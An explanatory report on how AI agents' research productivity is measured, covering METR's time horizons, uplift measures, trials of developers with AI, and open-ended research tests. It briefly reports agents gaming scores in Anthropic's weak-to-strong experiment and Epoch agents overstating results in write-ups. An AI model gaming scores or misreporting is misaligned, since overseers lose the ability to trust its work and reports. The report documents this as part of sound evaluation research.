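# Evidence on how productive AI agents are at research

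## What research productivity means and how it can be measured

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, such as a code editor, a command line and a web browser, so that it can take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Agents first came into wide use for writing software. Much research is also software work, especially in AI R&D (the research and engineering that produces new AI systems), and researchers now use agents for literature searches, experiments, data analysis and sometimes whole papers. Estimates of how much research agents get done, and how much faster they make the people who use them, depend heavily on the method of measurement.

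Measuring how productive agents are at research helps people decide whether researchers should stop doing most of it themselves and instead direct agents and check their results. The decision is pressing in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend for them, because the field has to keep up with systems that AI now helps to build. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether models can help alignment researchers as much as they help the people developing the next models. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that funders should stop paying for people who implement experiments and instead back senior researchers who can turn a vague worry into a precise question and judge which questions matter. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*,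 expect human work to move the same way, until researchers resemble a funding body assessing what its grants have produced. They are much less comfortable with this change because they think people will often fail to notice when the agents' work is wrong.

The forum post *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes two ways human and AI contributions to research might combine. In the additive model, alignment needs some total amount of research, to which people and agents both contribute, so an hour of human research counts for less as agents improve. In the multiplicative model, experts become managers of something like AI graduate students, and each added agent makes a good manager's hour more valuable. Which model is more accurate depends on which parts of the job agents can take over and how much human time it takes to direct and check them.

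### The stages of research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI R&D into four activities: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. This division roughly follows *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), a set of interviews with AI researchers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses a much finer division, with six categories and over sixty tasks. Its staff rate each task from 0 to 5 by how far they think current AI automates it. Seven stages are enough for most purposes.

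| Stage | The work | How easy it is to score |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Finding ideas, deciding which deserve the time | Hard: experts disagree, and the answer may take years |
| Designing | Picking methods, data and comparisons | Mixed: a flaw may show only later |
| Coding | Writing and debugging the experiment | Easy: the tests pass or fail |
| Running | Spreading jobs over machines, watching for failures | Easy: the run finishes or it does not |
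| Interpreting | Deciding what the numbers imply | Hard: the numbers rarely force one reading |
| Writing | Setting out claims and evidence | Mixed: facts are easier to check than emphasis |
| Review | Finding the errors in finished work | Mixed: an evaluator can count only the errors already known |

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as a mathematical proof, has a clear standard of success on which experts reliably agree. A fuzzy task has no such standard but can still be easy to judge, just as anyone can see whether a picture shows a bus without being able to write down exactly what makes it one. Fuzzy tasks become a problem when human judgement is also systematically wrong, as it is for many tasks in research. For example, physicists spent much of the nineteenth century believing that an aether carried light waves.

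The stages overlap more than a table suggests. Testing a model for bad behaviour with an automated adversary involves coding, but somebody or something also has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test situation, how to read an ambiguous transcript and what to report. An evaluator can also score a small part of the hardest stage, choosing a question. Chan and colleagues mention an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, although someone had to supply the two ideas and the benchmark first.

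Alignment research includes some problems where progress is easy to measure and others where it is not. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, point out that public benchmarks already exist for faults such as deception and flattery of the user, so an agent can try one fix after another and see how each scores. No such benchmark settles how people should supervise a system smarter than they are. For problems of the first kind, Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods at a scale people cannot match, and people then refine what the agents find.

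### Three kinds of evidence

Much of the evidence comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies the most advanced agents to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Donations fund most of its work. It has taken no funding from AI companies but accepts model access and large amounts of free usage from them.

The cheapest method is to give an agent a task, let it work without help and score the result with a program. An evaluator writes the instructions, prepares a computer with the necessary files, sets a budget and runs the agent, usually several times. If skilled people have done the same task, their times or scores serve as a human baseline. METR's best-known measure, from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is the time horizon, which is the time human experts need for tasks that an agent completes successfully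 50% of the time. Because evaluators can give every new model the same tasks, these scores are good for tracking trends, and Chan and colleagues treat them as a leading indicator of what AI could automate.

Time horizons are a poor guide to how much research gets done. They are measured on tasks that a program can score, which need a stated goal and a clear test, and this removes most of the choosing and interpreting that research involves. METR (2026), in a January note on the limits of time horizons, adds that developers train their models heavily on tasks that a program can grade, so such tasks tend to overstate the models' abilities. A 50% horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes half the time, and it doesn't mean that people can delegate all shorter work. Where mistakes are costly and hard to spot, an agent may need to succeed 98% of the time or more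 before delegating the task is worthwhile. Converting a horizon into a research speed-up would also require data on how long a person spends writing prompts, waiting, checking output and doing the rest by hand, which a test of an agent alone doesn't provide.

Comparing people who have AI with people who do not captures those minutes. A randomized trial assigns AI to people or tasks by chance, so that other differences average out. Such a trial can show that AI caused a change in speed on real work. METR ran one with software developers in 2025. Chan and colleagues propose comparing people alone, agents alone, and people with agents on the same tasks, which would help show whether people should become supervisors. If a person who mainly oversees an agent gets better results than the agent alone, the oversight is useful. If not, the person could spend that time on other work.

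Trials are slow and expensive, skilled participants differ a great deal, and each result covers only the tasks in the trial and the tools available that year. Once people rely on AI, some will not join a study that may forbid it, and those who do join may hold back the tasks on which they would miss it most. METR (2026) encountered this selection effect in its later work with developers. Surveys avoid it by asking people how much faster AI makes them, but the answers rely on their impressions.

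Finally, one can evaluate finished research. Systems such as Sakana's AI Scientist and Google's Co-Scientist produce papers, which reviewers read, or hypotheses, which biologists test in a laboratory. Only this kind of evidence can cover the whole process from question to conclusion. A successful laboratory test is stronger evidence than any number of favourable opinions, because its outcome does not depend on how persuasive the write-up was.

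A finished result is weak evidence of productivity unless one also knows how many attempts failed, who selected the result, and how much people helped. Reviewers can also miss errors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that when developers train agents on human approval, the errors that survive will be concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The central question of alignment can't be tested safely, because that would mean releasing a powerful system where it might do serious harm to see whether it does.

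### Uplift, and what it is a multiple of

Uplift is the factor by which access to AI raises a person's speed or the value of their output. Speed and value are not interchangeable, because people who get a new tool change how they spend their time. METR (2026) therefore asked about the two separately in its survey of AI users, defining value as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable".

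METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) distinguishes three measures of uplift from AI. Uplift on old tasks is how many times faster a person could do their pre-AI work with AI. Uplift on new tasks is how many times longer their current work would take without AI. Uplift in value is how many times more valuable their output is now than it was before AI, when they are free to rearrange their time. Value is usually what an employer or funder cares about, and it is the hardest to observe.

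METR gives the example of an engineer who writes four documents and four pull requests (packaged changes to a program) in an eight-hour day, spending an hour on each. AI halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each activity, and now produces four documents and eight pull requests. The old day's work would take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. The new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, an uplift of 50%. The gain in value is somewhere between the two. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, which is one of many possible assumptions, the gain is 41%. The measures differ more when AI saves more time. If a pull request falls from five hours to one, the uplift is 67% for the old day's work and 200% for the new day's work, and the gain in value is 124%.

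The gap is widest for work that nobody would have done without AI. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) describe how one of them began building personal apps once a coding agent could produce a working one in a single attempt. The agent cut months of effort to minutes, which is an enormous uplift on new tasks. But he had built essentially no such apps before, which is evidence that they were worth little to him relative to the effort of building them. METR calls these "Cadillac tasks". Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, gives workplace examples, including redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. The check may be worth having, but not worth the weeks it would once have taken, so a method that credits the researcher with those weeks will exaggerate the benefit. For the same reason, Epoch AI treats its estimates of how long an unaided engineer would take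 to write AI-era code as only an upper bound on the time saved.

The ordering, with value between old and new tasks, is a standard result from the theory of price indices, which addresses the same problem when shoppers switch to goods that have become cheaper. The result assumes that people know which tasks AI speeds up and divide their time to get the most value. METR concedes that people act on the speed-up they perceive, which may differ from the real one, and that the order could reverse in practice. The philosopher Toby Ord has also criticised the assumptions about how value depends on tasks, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*. Cunningham and Whitfill accept that these assumptions are simplifications but maintain that the main conclusion holds under broader ones.

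### The bottleneck arithmetic

Suppose coding takes 40% of a researcher's 40-hour week and AI makes it five times faster. The 16 hours of coding shrink to 3.2, the other 24 hours are unchanged, and the week's work now takes 27.2 hours. The researcher is 1/(0.6 + 0.08) = 1.47 times faster. Even if coding became instant, the other 24 hours would limit the speedup to 1/0.6 = 1.67. In general, when AI speeds up a share s of the work by a factor β, the work as a whole gets 1/((1 − s) + s/β) times faster. Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law.

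The formula's inputs are easy to get wrong. The five-fold speedup has to include the time spent checking the agent's code. If checking takes another four hours a week that the speedup leaves out, the overall gain drops from 1.47 to 1.28. The 40% has to be coding's share of working time before AI arrived. If it is the share afterwards, coding must have filled most of the old week, and the formula gives a gain of 2.6.

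The larger assumption is that the mix of tasks stays fixed, so that every project needs the same amount of code per hour of thinking, reading and writing. That makes 1.47 the uplift on old tasks, and the minimum gain in value if the researcher is free to choose a better mix. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, calculates the gain when the mix can change. It depends on how well extra code can replace other work, which economists express as an elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of zero, code cannot replace other work at all, and the gain is 1.47. At an elasticity of one, the researcher still codes for 40% of the week but writes five times as much code, and produces 1.9 times the value. At two, coding expands to about three quarters of the week and the gain is 2.6. The upper limit is five, for a researcher who could drop everything else and only write code, which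 is unrealistic for research.

The same researcher using the same tool can therefore truthfully report quite different uplifts. In the middle case, where the coding share stays at 40%, uplift is 1.47 measured on old tasks, 1.9 measured by value and 2.6 measured on new tasks. The maximum uplift if coding were instant also depends on the task mix. It is 1.67 if the mix is fixed and 2.8 if the elasticity of substitution is one half.

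Kwa uses this to check whether a researcher's mix has changed. Under a strictly fixed mix, the amount of code can't grow by more than the ceiling, so a researcher who produces many times more code than before must have changed the mix, unless the new code is just longer for the same function. The change may still be a bad one, because writing code with an agent can be fun and people may do more of it than their research needs.

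Even a correct figure for how much faster a researcher works does not measure how much faster the research goes, because AI experiments also need computing power, and a faster researcher does not get more of it. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt that if computing power stays the same, the overall pace of research rises with researcher uplift to the power 0.55. By that rule, the researcher who works 1.47 times faster speeds up the research 1.24 times, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5.

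## METR's tests of agents working alone

METR's first large comparison of agents with human researchers was RE-Bench, from November 2024. It consists of seven research engineering problems, such as making a low-level program for graphics chips run faster, or predicting from small training runs how a larger one would turn out. A program scores each solution. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored about twice as high as the agents. Those agents ran on 2024 models that are far behind today's, but the results still show that the time limit an evaluator picks can make agents look much better or much worse than experts.

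### How METR calculates a time horizon

The time horizon avoids this problem by using tasks of many lengths and finding the length at which an agent starts to fail. METR describes the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates as it tests new models.

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. These professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or the time a tester needed while checking the task. Each task must be one coherent piece of work, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a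 one-hour task done a thousand times.

METR then runs the agent on each task six times, up to a limit on time and on the amount of text the model may process. A program scores the runs, and reviewers look for any in which the agent got its score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

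Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is how long the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon and b is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. Doubling the task's length lowers the log-odds of success by b.

An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and b = 0.7 has a predicted success rate of 67% on one-hour tasks and 33% on four-hour tasks. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing by 0.7 gives 1.98, so the 80% horizon is almost two halvings below two hours, or about 30 minutes. The same curve would put the 98% horizon at two and a half minutes. METR doesn't report horizons at such high reliability, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate. It expects those horizons to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons do.

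An agent with a 50% success rate can also succeed reliably on some tasks and fail reliably on others. METR originally estimated GPT-5's 50% time horizon at around two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. This is better for a researcher than an even chance on every task, provided the researcher can learn which tasks the agent reliably fails.

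### The trend, and where the tasks run out

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number expected to take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. On the expanded set, the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 165 days on the old set. Since 2024, it has doubled every 89 days on the expanded set.

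Part of this acceleration comes from the change of tasks. With the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Its uncertainty ranges for the two doubling times since 2023 also overlap.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
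|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

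The intervals for the last two models are so wide because those models complete nearly every task. To estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the agent often fails, and few remain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports the figure for Opus 4.6, though Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the specific number literally. In January she predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, but by March she thought this was much too conservative.

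Because there are so few failures, the estimates depend more on choices in the analysis. In March, METR (2026) described a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that restrains the fitted curve. Fixing it lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

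By June, even 38 of METR's hardest software tasks no longer gave a quick upper bound on what a model, Claude Mythos 5, could do (METR, 2026). The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before. It still occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and on a separate, more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier R&D projects lasting several weeks.

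### The November 2026 update

METR's most recent attempt to extend the scale is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). It added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is a little faster than the post-2023 rate in Time Horizon 1.1. But the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, so any errors in them carry over into the horizon.

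The results were worse where the work required judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which is METR's own daily work, and had its researchers score the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They have improved somewhat at evaluation design, where METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. METR has too few such tasks to say how quickly the gap is closing, and Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

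METR had already begun to rely on other evidence. For its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It also ran a few tests, including Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report, and a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Based largely on that contest and Anthropic's information, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. It still thought, with some uncertainty, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI R&D. These summaries are less independent than a horizon measured on METR's own tasks, because much of the evidence came from Anthropic, which could also review and edit the summaries before METR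 approved them.

### Objections to the time horizon

Some objections concern METR's figures for how long the tasks take people. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with the uncertainty in those times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed much more. A systematic error in the times as large as the usual difference between one person and another would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that some experts fail is harder than the successful experts' times suggest. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder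 tasks to stronger people, but this possibility remains untested.

METR acknowledges that its intervals are very wide and has been adding long tasks. The added tasks help with the shortage of tasks, but less with the shortage of data on how long humans take to do them, because having several experts spend a week each on one task is expensive.

A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans may not always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. In the refit, difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold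 increases. Some of the growth that looks steady on METR's chart came from models moving through a range of task lengths where longer tasks were barely harder.

The people METR times are also new to the code. Someone who has worked on a project for years knows where things are and why earlier fixes failed, and can finish much faster than a contractor. METR says its times probably overstate how long an expert would need. It designed the tasks this way to be fair to both agents and people, and advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or freelancer. If a project's own researchers work three times as fast as the contractors, a 12-hour horizon corresponds to four hours of their work. This bias is opposite to the one from failed attempts, and nobody knows how nearly the two cancel out.

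The most serious objection to applying these results to research is that tasks a program can score are too tidy. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. METR rejects that reading because most jobs involve other people and less clear-cut goals. Its original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and its later work found that they performed substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it.

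METR measured part of this drop in March 2026. It asked maintainers of open-source projects, who decide which changes go into the code, to review AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected about half of them, for reasons such as poor code quality and ignoring the project's conventions. Changes that passed the tests therefore often still needed work. The agents might have been able to do that work themselves, but unlike human contributors, they had no chance to revise their code after a review.

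Data from inside AI companies suggests a much larger gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own employees' tasks with time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. At an 80% success rate, the models could do tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after an adjustment) and nine minutes at Google, as Faisal reports. The extrapolated horizons for the same models were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

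These ratios are less reliable than they look, partly because METR didn't measure the longer horizons. Naam instead used extrapolations from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, so the ratios include any error in converting that score into hours. Some of the employees' tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum. Even a much smaller gap would matter to a research manager, though, because real assignments resemble the employees' tasks more than METR's.

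### Tests on open-ended research

Well-defined tasks don't show whether agents can do the parts of research that are hard to score, so several groups have given agents real research questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public and asked researchers who had written that paper to grade the result. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same problem.

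METR's tests used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, a topic close to alignment research. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a model for tabular data has changed from the data it was built on. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage, separate funds for computing, and full internet access. It could also send drafts to AI reviewers.

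Both papers clearly failed, with the persona paper scoring 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The agents did better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Before the results were known, 9 of 11 collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve.

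The agents made poor choices. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors', but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them quickly. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, made no fundamental changes of direction afterwards, and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

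More checking by AI didn't fix the papers. When the agents reviewed their own work, they never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that the human graders later raised. But they listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones, and they responded to the reviews by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of rethinking the study. Because both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the AI reviewers recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper.

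Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the agent software OpenAI makes for it, and found nearly all the same failures, so a fault in the first setup is less likely to explain them. Newer models have since overtaken both of the models tested, and the evaluation-design results in METR's update suggest that judgment is improving, but it is not known how much this would raise the grades.

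In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the human method, and after thousands of dollars' worth of experiments they achieved 15% and 2% of its gain, respectively. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent. The problem had a clear numerical score, but this evidently did not make it easy. The agents' write-ups also overstated their results, so a supervisor who read only those would have overestimated the work.

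### A test on an alignment problem

Agents have done much better on one alignment research problem, weak-to-strong supervision. Researchers train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers, as a stand-in for people supervising a system smarter than they are. The score is the share of the performance gap that the training recovers, from 0 if the strong model ends up no better than the weak one to 1 if it does as well as it would have after training on correct answers.

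Anthropic reported such a test in *Automated Alignment Researchers*. Two of its researchers spent seven days working on four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five more days, sharing their findings, and recovered 97%. This took about 800 hours of agent time and cost around $18,000.

This result was measured against a different standard from Epoch's, so the two are less opposed than they look. Epoch's agents had to match a successful new method, while Anthropic's had to beat one week of work by two people, which Kirgis and colleagues call a "bounded human comparison". The best method from Anthropic's agents also worked less well outside the original experiment. It recovered 94% of the gap on new maths problems but 47% on coding, and it made no statistically significant difference when Anthropic tried it on Claude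 Sonnet 4 with its production training system.

The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the maths task, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher and had the strong model pick that answer. On a coding task, another ran the code against tests and read off the right answers. Anthropic's researchers excluded these cases, which they could catch because they knew what the score was supposed to measure and checked how the agents had reached it.

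## Trials of people working with AI

A trial times the person and the tool together, so it includes the prompting and checking that tests of agents alone leave out. Most trials of AI coding tools before 2025 found large gains, but they used unrealistic tasks or unreliable measures of output. Peng and colleagues found a speed-up of 56% when programmers wrote a simple web server, a task that is unlike most software work and probably close to many examples in the models' training data. Other researchers studied real jobs but counted lines of code or pull requests, which AI can increase without getting more done. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid both problems by timing real work that developers had defined in advance.

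### METR's 2025 trial

METR's trial used AI tools from February to June 2025 and covered 16 developers and 246 tasks. The developers worked on open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. The projects averaged ten years old and more than a million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and split up any that would take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. After these forecasts, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on the task, so they couldn't tailor the task to the tool. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens, sent the finished code through the project's normal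 review and reported their hours, including any spent on revisions.

Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Before the trial they had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts also predicted savings, with economists forecasting 39% and machine-learning experts 38%.

The developers were fairly good at judging which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they were wrong about whether AI would speed them up or slow them down. Random assignment gave the AI group slightly harder tasks, and the 19% slowdown is corrected for this. Without the correction, the AI tasks took 34% longer.

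Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew the code very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI's output was unreliable, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. The slowdown was greater on tasks the developers knew better. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. In the screen recordings of AI tasks, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and 4% waiting for it. The trial was too small to test each explanation reliably, so all five are tentative.

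Developers also wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when they could use AI, so a study that counted lines would have found a large gain in the same work. Some developers said working with AI took less effort, which may help explain why they thought it was faster.

Sixteen developers is a small sample, and the interval almost reaches zero, so the true slowdown could have been trivial. The evidence that the developers misjudged AI's effect is stronger. Even at the bottom of the interval, AI made the tasks take 2% longer, while the developers believed it had saved them 20% of their time. The developers also reported their own hours, which is another weakness, but because they thought AI was helping, any misreporting would probably have been in its favour.

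The participants' familiarity with the code is a more serious limit on applying the trial's results to research. Becker and colleagues note that their results are compatible with large speed-ups on new projects or unfamiliar code. Much research code is new and written for one experiment, which should suit AI better than a ten-year-old project with strict standards. The trial more closely matches the work of someone maintaining a large training system they helped build.

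Inexperience with Cursor may also explain the slowdown, since only 44% of the developers had used it before, although 93% had used language models. But developers with Cursor experience slowed down by a similar amount, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use, which makes this explanation less likely. The trial can't show what effect hundreds of hours of use would have.

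All of this evidence is about early-2025 tools. At the time, agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a change but left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. Becker and colleagues expected that more reliable models would speed up the same kind of work, perhaps soon.

### Why the follow-up gave no reliable number

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR (2026) published the raw estimates but warned that they are probably a bad guide to AI's real effect.

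| Developers | Change in time when AI is allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join a study that would forbid it for a randomly chosen half of their tasks. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand, because the study might forbid AI for them.

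A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if developers keep some tasks out of it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI makes no difference to seven of them but cuts the other three to 12 minutes each. Across all ten, AI reduces the work from 20 hours to 14.6, a saving of 27%. If the developer keeps those three out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse by giving developers less reason to work without AI. Some were also less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers mostly gave up on the long tasks, the completed ones would make work without AI look faster than it was.

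Agents also made it hard to measure how long a task took, because developers often did something else while an agent was running. Some developers said that the finished work differed in quality with AI, or that AI had changed which tasks they attempted, and comparing hours doesn't measure either effect.

METR concludes that the estimates are probably a lower bound on the speed-up, and that developers were likely gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year before. Only a minority of developers and tasks seem to have dropped out, which limits the bias. However, the developers who dropped out include the heaviest users of AI, whose experience may be the best guide to how researchers will work later. Their refusal to work without AI shows that they value it but not how much time it saves them, since the developers in the first trial also liked tools that were slowing them down.

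### What people believe about their own gains

Surveys can include people who would refuse to give up AI. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three questions about the value of their work, the median reported gains were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR had expected the figure for speed to be higher than those for value, in line with its work on task substitution.

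On one of the value questions, respondents also estimated that the gain in March 2025 had been 1.3 times. Developers in METR's first trial forecast a similar gain in speed that spring, a 24% time saving that would make them about 1.3 times as fast, while the tools were slowing them down. The two groups did different work, and value isn't the same as speed, so the trial doesn't disprove the respondents' estimate. But it shows that people can sincerely report a gain of that size when the real effect is a loss.

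In the trial, developers working with AI took about 1.5 times as long as they believed. If the survey's respondents were wrong by the same factor, their reported threefold speed-up would be twofold. Nobody knows whether the error is still that large. METR knows of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that collected both beliefs and measurements of the same thing from the same people.

The highest answers look the least reliable. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could examine public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. Their estimates may be more realistic because they know about the 2025 trial, but they could also be overcorrecting or doing work that AI helps less. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may not be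 typical of technical workers.

### A pilot with one fixed task

METR has since tried to avoid the refusal problem by giving everyone AI and varying only the model. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a note published on 30 November, describes a pilot that randomly assigned each participant to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of active work to make the same fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 users' eight-hour result, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

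METR set the task, so participants couldn't hold back the work they least wanted to do without AI. Counting only the time people spent actively working should also make it easier to account for agents that run in the background.

The pilot compares two models, so it doesn't measure how much either helps compared with no AI. If Opus 4.6 doubles a person's speed on this task, Fable 5 would make them 3.6 times as fast as they would be without AI. If Opus 4.6 makes no difference, Fable 5 would make them 1.8 times as fast. Repeating the experiment with each new model could track how uplift changes, but measuring total uplift would still require someone to do the task without AI.

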